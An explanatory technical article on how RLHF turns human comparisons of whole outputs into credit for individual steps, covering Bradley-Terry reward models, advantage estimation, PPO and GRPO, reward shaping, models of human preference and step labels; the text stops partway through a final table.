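# How human feedback is assigned to earlier steps of a model's behaviour

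## From one human comparison to a signal for every step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula but people can recognise good behaviour, such as a robot's backflip or a helpful answer. With a language model, developers usually start by training it to follow instructions. They then ask people to compare two or more outputs, and train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher under the second model.

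A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). People compare whole answers, but each training update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Training therefore has to use the judgement "answer A is better than answer B" to decide how to change the probability of, say, the fortieth token of A. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the term to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and note that psychologists were calling it the distal reward problem by 1943. Both names refer to the difficulty caused by the delay between an action and its effect.

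A *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions being judged, such as the tokens of a response, the turns of a conversation or the actions of an agent. A *step* is one unit of a trajectory, and the unit varies between studies. A *segment* is a continuous part of a trajectory, such as a short clip. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability. The *reward model* is the second model from the procedure above, which developers fit to human comparisons and which gives behaviour a numerical score.

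### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons are popular partly because people are bad at giving absolute scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to score consistently. But a training algorithm wants numbers, and the standard bridge from choices to numbers is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability of preferring A depend only on the difference:

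$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the rating gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, both answering the prompt $x$, the loss is

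$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

If the model already scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, the loss is about 0.13 and training barely changes the scores. If it scores the preferred response two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training raises that response's score and lowers the other's.

The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the result. It uses a single score for each item and doesn't specify how the item's steps contribute to it, so the division of credit among the steps has to be determined separately.

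The human verdicts from which each token's signal is derived are also noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because human error does not disappear even when one clip is obviously better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its instruction-following InstructGPT models, reports that trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

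### Summed scores and single scores

Christiano and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to say which they preferred, whether the two were equally good, or whether they could not compare them (the researchers threw those last cases out). The reward model gave a score to every step, meaning one observation together with one action, and the score of a clip was the sum over its steps:

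$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips, and $\hat r$ is the learned step score. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a sum of step scores in place of a single score. Nobody labelled individual steps, so the step scores are chosen to make the sums fit the human choices. The data can partly determine these scores because similar moments appear in many clips, with different moments around them.

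The sum has no discounting, so a stumble in the first half-second lowers the total as much as one in the last. Christiano and colleagues note that this can be read as assuming the judge does not care when things happen within the clip, and that modelling a discount would also have been reasonable. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum of rewards within a segment its partial return. They found that nearly all the recent work they reviewed assumed people judge by partial return. They proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones.

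With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, it did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest this may have been because the reward model gave positive scores to any behaviour typically followed by high reward. If so, the reward model did part of the credit assignment before the training algorithm began.

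Clip length was a compromise. Single frames did much worse on the robot tasks. The model learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of full trajectories because of its simulated judges, and acknowledges that this makes credit assignment harder than short segments would.

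For language models, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine complete responses to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. To build their reward model, they took a language model and replaced its word-predicting layer with one that outputs a single number for the prompt and response together. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the default version, in which the network reads the whole text and a linear layer converts its internal state at the last token into the score.

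Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, write out what this means token by token. For a response whose last token is number $T$,

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0, & t < T \\ R(x, y), & t = T \end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse. The answer opens with "Yes", and the reward model gives the whole answer a score of 0.8. All of that score goes to the token that marks the end of the text, so "Yes" receives zero even though it settles the question. A reward given only at the last step is called a *terminal reward*. Li and colleagues propose dividing the score among the tokens instead.

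However, Ouyang and colleagues also applied a small penalty, called a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, at every token for drifting away from the model they had started from. Earlier tokens therefore do get a signal of their own, but it contains no human judgment.

The two designs date from 2017 and 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert still gives the later one, the last-token score, as the default architecture, and writes that Bradley-Terry models do the majority of preference tuning. Attempts to refine the loss have not displaced it. Meta added a term to the loss for Llama 2's reward model to reflect how strongly the labeler preferred one response, then dropped the term in Llama 3 when its benefit shrank. Other reward models place scores inside a response. An *outcome reward model* predicts at each token whether the final answer will be correct, and learns this from the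 final result alone. Lambert describes these models as a niche in the literature. A *process reward model* scores the end of each reasoning step, and training it requires a label for each step.

Human comparisons now play a smaller part in training. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, includes a large stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and uses preference reward models only in a final mixed stage. The reports on Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 each describe training at least nine specialist models, then merging their skills into one final model by distillation. GLM-5's developers ran three stages of reinforcement learning before the same kind of merger. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details, so outsiders can't tell how their training assigns credit. Checkable answers don't remove the problem of assigning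 credit to earlier steps, because the reward for a correct answer, like a human score, comes only at the end of the solution.

### How the algorithm spreads a terminal reward

The algorithms in use belong to a family known as policy gradient methods. They nudge the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

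The gradient term gives the direction of change that makes action $a_t$ more likely in situation $s_t$. The weight $\Psi_t$ sets the size of that change, and a negative weight makes the action less likely. In practice, that weight *is* the credit of step $t$. Schulman and colleagues list six valid choices for it. The crudest is the total reward of the trajectory, which is the same for every step. It is correct on average but very noisy, because it mixes the effect of one action with the effects of all the others, and the noise gets worse as trajectories lengthen.

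A better weight compares what happened with what one would have expected anyway. The *value* $V(s_t)$ is the total reward expected from a given point onward if the current policy carries on. The *advantage* is how much better an action is than the policy's average action at that point:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

where $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total after taking that particular action. A positive advantage means that the action did better than the policy's habit, so training should make it more likely.

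Nobody knows the true values, so another network, the value function or critic, estimates them. Unlike the reward model, which rates a finished answer, the value function predicts at every token how much reward is still to come, and its targets change whenever the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues started their value function as a copy of the reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because larger reward models trained less stably and so made poor starting points for the value function.

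From these estimates comes the quantity at the centre of the method, the change in expectation across a single step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards when it is below 1. The *generalised advantage estimate* of Schulman and colleagues adds up these changes from the present step onward, with fading weights:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

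When $\lambda = 0$, only the first term remains, so a step gets credit only for the immediate change in the value estimate. When $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, and the credit is the reward that actually followed minus the value before the step. Schulman and colleagues describe the choice of $\lambda$ as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Setting $\lambda = 1$ introduces no bias, however inaccurate the value function is, but the estimate is noisy. Setting $\lambda = 0$ makes the estimate much less noisy, but every error in the value function directly affects the credit. They consider bias more dangerous than variance because extra data can't remove it.

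These parameters have a large effect on long texts. If a response of about 500 tokens is rewarded only at the end, less than 1% of the reward would reach the first token with $\gamma = 0.99$. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by using no discount. But $\lambda$ has a similar effect on the direct route. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the change at the final token has a weight of about 0.6% in the estimate for a token 100 places earlier. The human judgement then affects early tokens almost entirely through the value function, so the accuracy of their credit depends on the accuracy of its predictions.

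A critic's prediction is only a stand-in for a measurement of what a token caused until someone checks it by going back to the same state, trying a different action and comparing the results. Zhang (2026) stresses this point in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models.

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) made this approach standard for language models. It takes the advantages as given and limits how far one round of updates can change the model. This limit doesn't affect how credit is divided among tokens. At the setting Ouyang and colleagues chose, once a token's probability has changed by 20% in the rewarded direction, changing it further doesn't improve the training objective.

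*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does away with the value function. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, each response gets one score $R_i$, and the advantage is that score relative to the group:

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

The right-hand side contains no $t$, so every token of a response gets the same advantage, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) notes. Suppose that two of eight solutions to a maths problem are correct, and that correct solutions score 1 and wrong ones 0. Each token of the two correct solutions then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each token of the six wrong ones gets about −0.58. If a correct solution includes a false start that the model later repaired, the tokens of the false start also get +1.73. If all eight solutions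 are correct, or all are wrong, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that softens this a little by using rewards on intermediate steps. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow. Implementations also differ in how they average over tokens. The original GRPO averaged within each response first, which gives a token in a long response less weight than a token in a short one. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now offer an average over all the tokens in the group, which weights them equally and which the paper describes as fairer for long chains of reasoning. This changes how much each response counts relative to the others, but all tokens within a response still share one advantage.

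Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter trajectories. But trajectories have grown. Zhang puts a typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens, and DeepSeek R1's average on a set of competition problems at about 23,000. Agents repairing software in one set-up took around 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Under a uniform advantage, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it.

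### The same answer under different rules

Suppose an answer has three steps, such as three sentences, and the reward model gives the finished answer a reward of 6. The value function's estimate of that reward is 3 before the first step, 5 before the second and 4 before the third, so it rises after the first step and falls slightly after the second. Rewards are not discounted, and the value after the last step is 0 because no reward remains.

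The changes in expectation are $5 - 3 = 2$ for the first step, $4 - 5 = -1$ for the second, and $6 - 4 = 2$ for the third. With $\lambda = 0$, these changes are the advantages. With $\lambda = 1$, each step's advantage is the final score minus the value before that step: $6 - 3 = 3$, $6 - 5 = 1$ and $6 - 4 = 2$. For the group method, this example assumes that the group's average score, including this answer, is 3, and omits the division by the group's spread.

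| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at the step | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Value estimated before the step | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.5 | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| Advantage, group average of 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |

The second step's advantage is $-1 + 2\lambda$, so training makes that step less likely when $\lambda$ is below one half and more likely when it is above. The human judgement and the answer are the same in every row, so whether the model learns to repeat that sentence depends on the engineer's choice of $\lambda$.

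Which row is right depends on whether the value function is accurate. Suppose the true value before the second step was 3, not 5. Then the $\lambda = 0$ row should have been 0, +1, +2, so the error gave the first step undeserved credit and made a helpful second step look harmful. In the $\lambda = 1$ row, the same correction changes only the second step, from +1 to +3. The group method doesn't use the intermediate values, so their errors can't affect it, but it also can't distinguish between the steps. It agrees with $\lambda = 1$ on the first step because the group average and the first value both estimate the score of an answer to this prompt before any of it is written.

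### Three separate choices

Three decisions determine how a human judgment is assigned to a step: where the reward model places its scores, how the training algorithm spreads them, and when the person judges. Discussions of "better credit assignment" often fail to distinguish these decisions, and an experiment that changes one is weak evidence about the others.

If values are exact, it makes no difference where a reward model puts a fixed total. Suppose the reward model in the example had scored the three steps 1, 2 and 3 instead of giving 6 at the end. Value means reward still to come, so accurate values would drop by the reward already collected, from 3, 5 and 4 to 3, 4 and 1. The changes in expectation are then $1 + 4 - 3 = 2$, $2 + 1 - 4 = -1$ and $3 - 1 = 2$, the same as before. Schulman and colleagues, building on earlier work on reward shaping, give the general result that moving reward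 between steps in this way leaves the true advantages unchanged. Placement matters in practice because real value functions are inexact and take time to learn, and because group methods have none. Summing the rewards from each step onward, without normalising, would weight the steps 6, 5 and 3 under the new placement, compared with 6, 6 and 6 under the old.

None of these calculations takes into account when the person makes the judgement. Christiano's contractors saw a second or two of play and not what came after it. Ouyang's labelers read complete answers, but most of the prompts came from customers, and the labelers never saw what a customer did with the reply. Both groups gave *immediate feedback*, a judgement made before the consequences are known. In *hindsight feedback*, the judge first sees real or simulated consequences. If an answer reads well but fails a week later, an immediate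 judgement scores it highly, and every rule in the table above passes that high score back to the steps. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they asked labelers, early in the project, to mark potentially harmful outputs. They dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

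## What comparisons of whole trajectories can reveal about single steps

A reward model that gives a three-sentence answer a total of 6 could assign 0, 0 and 6 to the three sentences, or 2, 3 and 1. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two totals, so both versions predict the same choice whenever someone compares this answer with another complete answer, and more comparisons of that kind can't distinguish them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that no amount of preference data can tell apart two reward functions that induce the same preferences over trajectories.

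### Moving reward between steps

The two splits differ by a pattern that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, potential-based shaping. Give every prefix of the answer a number $\Phi$, its potential, and add to each step's reward the change in potential across that step:

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text before step $t$. Let the potential be 0 before the answer begins, 2 after the first sentence, 5 after the second and 0 at the end. The changes are +2, +3 and −5, which turn 0, 0, 6 into 2, 3, 1. In the sum over a whole answer every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so that

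$$\sum_t r'_t = \sum_t r_t + \Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

and the total stays at 6 because both remaining potentials are zero. (With a discount factor, the added term is $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$.) The starting potential can also be some other constant, since adding the same number to every total changes no comparison.

For text, every possible way to split an answer's total reward among its steps arises in this way. If a second set of step rewards gives each complete answer the same total as the first, the potential of a prefix can be defined as the running difference between the two sets up to that point. This difference starts at zero and, because the totals agree, ends at zero. Comparisons of complete answers therefore leave the split open, except that an opening sentence shared by two answers must get the same score in both.

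The true advantages stay the same, as they did in the earlier example, where reward was moved between steps. From a prefix $s$ onward, the added terms sum to $-\Phi(s)$, so $V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s)$ and $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. Therefore $Q - V$ doesn't change under any policy. The optimal policies also stay the same, a result Skalse et al. credit to Ng et al.

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, so this ambiguity doesn't matter for finding one. It does matter when someone uses the step scores to find out which sentence led to the verdict, because the second sentence contributed nothing under one split and half the total under the other.

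Shaping does change the estimated advantages. If each step's weight is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, shaping changes it from $R$ to $R - \Phi(s_t)$, or from 6, 6, 6 to 6, 4, 1 in the example. The average direction of the update stays the same because $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the step, but the amount of noise changes. Subtracting a potential close to the true value removes the predictable part of the reward and leaves a much steadier signal, while a potential that varies erratically between prefixes adds noise.

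The way the reward is split also affects how quickly the model learns. Suppose the algorithm credits each step with the one-step change in expectation ($\lambda = 0$) and its value function initially predicts zero everywhere. Only the last sentence gets credit at first under the split 0, 0, 6, and the earlier ones get none until the value function has learned. All three get credit from the first update under 2, 3, 1. But a split such as 9, −8, 5 also adds up to 6, and it would at first discourage the second sentence even if that sentence was helpful.

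### Three accounts of what a preference expresses

Clips that begin and end in the middle of a trajectory seem to offer a way out. Shaping changes the total of such a clip by $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$, which usually isn't zero, so comparing clips could narrow down the split. That works only if people judge a clip by adding up the rewards inside it. There are at least two other things they might be doing, and each account puts a different score into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a clip that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$:

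$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

The star marks values under an optimal policy, so regret is the negative sum of the optimal advantages, and lower is better. When each action has only one possible outcome, regret simplifies to $V^*(s_0) - \big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\big)$, which is the optimal value of the starting state minus the sum of the clip's rewards and the optimal value of its final state. The $V$ in the bootstrapped return has no star because it reflects what the judge expects to happen next, which may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) developed the bootstrapped-return account in general form, after Knox and colleagues had briefly explored a version with optimal values.

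Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car heads for the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car starts out on course for a crash but ends with only a scrape. Their other example is buying a lottery ticket. The table uses illustrative numbers for both examples, with a reward of -100 for a crash and -1 for a scrape. The ticket costs a dollar and has one chance in ten million of paying a million dollars, so buying it loses 90 cents on average.

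| Clip | Partial return | Regret (lower is better) | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car about to hit the wall | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Someone buys a winning ticket | +999,999 | 0.90 | +999,999 |
| Someone keeps the dollar | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car that is about to crash scores better on partial return, because the penalty falls outside the clip. The escape scores better on both regret and bootstrapped return. In the ticket example, the winner scores better on partial return and bootstrapped return, while the person who kept the dollar scores better only on regret. A coding agent that deploys its work without running the tests and gets lucky is like the winning ticket buyer. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that instructions or interface design can influence which one they judge.

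Regret also adjusts for a bad start. A driver who does the best possible has zero regret whether they start from a hopeless position or a safe one, but their bootstrapped return is lower from the hopeless position.

The accounts agree when tokens are the steps and the comparison is between complete answers to a single prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt, each token determines the next state, and no reward follows the last token. Knox and colleagues note that regret then gives the same choice probabilities as partial return, and so does bootstrapped return, since $V(s_n)$ is zero. The accounts differ for clips, unfinished answers and single replies in an ongoing conversation.

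Developers could ask people to compare the openings of two answers in the hope of settling how reward is divided among steps. If the judges use bootstrapped return, meaning the reward so far plus what they expect from the rest, a reward model that adds up step scores can fit their choices by giving each step $r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$. This is the shaping formula, with the judge's expectations $V$ as the potential. Such comparisons do favour a particular division, but that division reflects the judge's forecast of how each answer would continue. A poor forecast doesn't change the optimal policy, as long as the judge expects no further reward once an answer is complete, but it may slow training.

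### Judges with mistaken beliefs

The forecast matters more when the learner infers the person's goals from the choices. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot that should reach a treasure on a grid. A judge who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right will prefer a clip in which the robot moves left. If the learner knows the real layout and assumes the choice reflects regret, it has to infer a large reward at the left edge to explain the choice, and the robot will go there and bump into the wall. If the learner assumes the choice reflects bootstrapped return, it can attribute the mistake to $V$ and still infer the correct reward.

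The paper's Alignment Theorem gives two conditions under which this separation works in general. First, some reward function represents the person's preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. Second, the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, using a single picture of the world in which the starting point has no permanent effect. This picture need not be accurate. If both conditions hold, some pair of a reward function and a value function reproduces all the person's preferences between clips, and in any such pair the reward function expresses the person's real goals.

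Separating a judge's goal from the judge's expectations takes more data. In a simulation on a five-by-five grid, Marklund and Van Roy recovered the same reward from two artificial judges who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the grid wraps around. They needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using clips that end in the same state sped this up, because the judge's expectations then cancel out.

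### When preferences identify a reward

Knox and colleagues ask what one could learn from infinitely many comparisons that cover every pair of segments of a given length. They call a preference model identifiable if every reward function that best fits such data has the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not the choices contain noise.

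They also prove that partial return can fail in three settings.

When people choose without error, comparisons by partial return can fail to reveal which action is better. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0 or a gamble with even odds, in which a loss gives −10. People who judge by partial return will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether a win gives 11 or 9. But the gamble averages 0.5 if a win gives 11 and −0.5 if it gives 9, so it is worth taking only in the first case. People who judge by regret would rank both outcomes of the gamble above the safe action in the first case and below it in the second. Partial return can also fail when outcomes are certain. Suppose leaving a maze directly gives −10 and a detour takes two steps. The detour is better if each step gives −4 and worse if each gives −6, but in one-step clips both kinds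 of step rank above the direct exit. Noise in people's choices makes comparisons by partial return more informative here, because the error rate carries information about the size of the gap.

Adding a constant to the reward of every step raises the partial return of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them doesn't change. But if the task can end early or late, the optimal policy may change. For example, an agent that gets a reward of −1 for every step in a maze should leave quickly, but if 2 is added to each reward, it should stay forever. Comparisons between complete answers of different lengths do constrain this constant, because the longer answer gains more from it.

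If people compare segments by partial return, the sum of rewards within each segment, then comparisons of one-step segments can't show how much the future should count, because the discount factor has no effect on a sum with one term. Knox and colleagues put InstructGPT and several other language models in this one-step category, treating a whole reply as one step of a conversation. Under partial return, comparisons of single replies give no information on whether a chatbot should please the user now or ask a clarifying question that helps more a turn later. If people compare by regret instead, the comparisons can provide this information, because regret already includes an action's effect on the future.

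The theorem for regret rests on strong assumptions about the judges. They must be able to recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues concede is less true when the judge lacks expertise. They must also prefer a good decision to a lucky result. If a reviewer can't tell which of two database designs will handle heavy load, their preference doesn't reflect regret in this sense, and the theorem's guarantee for infinite data doesn't apply to it. Still, regret predicted the human choices that Knox and colleagues collected better than partial return did.

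Even ideal judges' preferences would not determine how to divide credit among the steps. Shaping leaves the optimal advantages unchanged, and regret depends only on those advantages, so every shaped version of a reward produces the same preferences. The theorem therefore identifies a family of reward functions with the same optimal policies. For the three-sentence answer, that family includes both the rewards 0, 0, 6 and the rewards 2, 3, 1.

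### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Developers have to assume one of the three accounts without knowing which their judges follow. Marklund and Van Roy worked out what happens when that assumption is wrong and data is unlimited. In the table, "yes" means the learned reward is guaranteed to match the person's goals.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
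|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

For people who choose by regret, the table is based on the assumption that the learner knows how the environment works, so the reward only has to rank policies correctly in that environment. The other rows use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank futures correctly whatever the environment's rules are. The last row therefore has a "no" under partial return, even though a judge's expectations can act as harmless shaping when people compare openings of the same answer.

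The most common mismatch is probably between a person who chooses by regret and a learner that assumes the person chooses by partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. Both models of choice add up a score for each step, so the fitting procedure is the same, and it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. The developer then gives this approximation to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward.

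Mistaking the exact advantage for a reward does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the most an agent can collect from any state is 0, which it does by always taking the highest-scoring action. The optimal policies are the same as under the true reward, whatever the discount factor. Using the advantage as a reward is equivalent to shaping the true reward with $\Phi = V^*$, a potential that Ng and his co-authors had recommended because the resulting value function is zero everywhere and therefore easy to learn. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action by trial and error) learned faster from approximate advantages than from the true reward.

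But learned advantages contain errors, and the best action in a state may score slightly above or below 0. In a task that can go on indefinitely, these small errors add up. If the agent can loop back to an earlier state and collect a positive total on the way, it will do best by circling forever. If every loop has a negative total, it will try to finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared maximising the total score with simply taking the top-scoring action in each state, over 1,080 runs in 90 small grid worlds. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding transitions from after the end of the task to the training data moved the top scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

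Knox and colleagues apply the same argument to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of each reply, ignoring later turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since a reply can affect the rest of the conversation, but if the score is an advantage, it already includes later turns and maximising it reply by reply is correct. The code is identical in both cases. They think this may explain why training based on partial return works as well as it does, but they warn against relying on it, because the accidental bias towards stopping or continuing is often present. They take no position on how to credit the tokens within a reply.

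### Are labels for each step necessary?

If comparisons of totals leave the step rewards open, it seems natural to pay people to label the steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that under certain conditions such labels offer no large statistical advantage. Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, with only the total reward of each one. It looks for step rewards whose sums match the totals as closely as possible, fills in the missing labels with them, and then runs any algorithm designed for step labels. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learned rewards $\hat r$ misjudge the expected total $J(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ by at most about

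$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some action in some state and how often the data contain it. Learning from step labels depends on the same ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals doesn't have to depend on the corresponding ratio for entire trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. The remaining gap between learning from totals and learning from step labels is therefore at most a polynomial in $H$.

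The result is surprising because errors on different steps can cancel. A learner might rate one step 5 points too high and a later one 5 points too low, and the total would still fit. But many trajectories reach the same state by different routes and leave it in different directions. For the errors to cancel on all of them, the error accumulated before that state must be nearly the same on every common route into it. An error that depends only on the state is a potential in the sense used above. So the learner can still get individual step rewards wrong, but mostly in ways that don't affect the comparison of policies.

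The conditions are restrictive:

- The data must come from one fixed policy. Whether the result carries over to a model that generates new data during training is an open question.
- The true step reward has to be among the candidates.
- The data have to cover whatever policy the learner might end up with. A more cautious algorithm can reduce this to covering the optimal policy.
- The state must contain everything that matters for what comes next, so that the route to it makes no further difference.

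With preferences instead of numerical totals, the bound gains a factor of $V_{\max}e^{2V_{\max}}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total. If $V_{\max}$ is 6, the exponential alone is about 160,000. Jia and colleagues consider this kind of dependence a feature of the Bradley-Terry model, and it appears throughout the theory of RLHF. It arises because people nearly always choose an answer that is far better than the alternative, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

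A more serious limitation is that Jia and colleagues' theorem gives little reassurance about token-level credit in language models. When each token is a step, the state is the entire text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. There are then no alternative routes with which to check for cancelling errors, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states becomes coverage of whole trajectories. They make this point about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and so gives tokens only implicit rewards, but it applies just as much to an explicit reward model. A neural network may still do better than the bound suggests by treating similar prefixes alike. The theorem fits robots much more closely, because a robot's position and speed can summarise its past.

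Developers can also produce step labels without human labellers by returning to an intermediate step, letting some policy finish the task many times, and averaging the results. Jia and colleagues show that using these averages to reward each step by its advantage under that policy leads to the right optimal policy, even if the policy that finishes the task is a poor one. Rewarding each step by the expected total $Q$ instead can fail, and they construct a task in which doing so lowers the total by at least a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 1.

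Adding up $Q$ across steps counts the same future reward several times. Suppose route A gives a reward of 0.6 at its second step, while route B offers a choice at its second step between rewards of 1 and 0. The finishing policy would take route A, but if placed on route B it always picks 0. On route A, $Q$ is 0.6 at both steps, which adds up to 1.2. On route B with the better choice, $Q$ is 0 and then 1, which adds up to only 1, so the learner picks route A. The advantages are 0 and 0 on route A, and −0.6 and +1 on route B. Their sum is 0.4 higher on route B, which matches the difference between the two routes' rewards.

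### When the record leaves something out

Returning to an intermediate step is easy when the state is just text. With an agent, it also means restoring the files, web pages and servers to how they were at that step. Zhang's 2026 survey gives two propositions about what follows when the state can be restored and when it can't.

If both runs start from the exact state before the step and are treated identically after it, the average difference in outcome between the original action and an alternative is an unbiased measure of the step's credit. That credit depends on the alternative chosen and on the policy that continues the task. A mediocre search query may get positive credit compared with doing nothing, but negative credit compared with the agent's usual query. Using the same random numbers for both runs can reduce noise without changing what the experiment measures.

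Without restoration, the text of the trajectory, the action and the outcome may not determine whether a step helped or did damage. Zhang proves this with a small construction, which can be illustrated by an agent that looks after a server. Half the time, the server has a fault that the log doesn't show. The agent restarts the server exactly when the fault is present (perhaps prompted by a signal outside the log), and every run succeeds. The log therefore shows identical text, a restart in half the runs, and a reward of 1 each time. Both rows of the following table fit that log. The outcomes that actually occur are in bold.

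| | Fault, restart | Fault, no restart | No fault, restart | No fault, no restart | Average effect of a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** | +½ |
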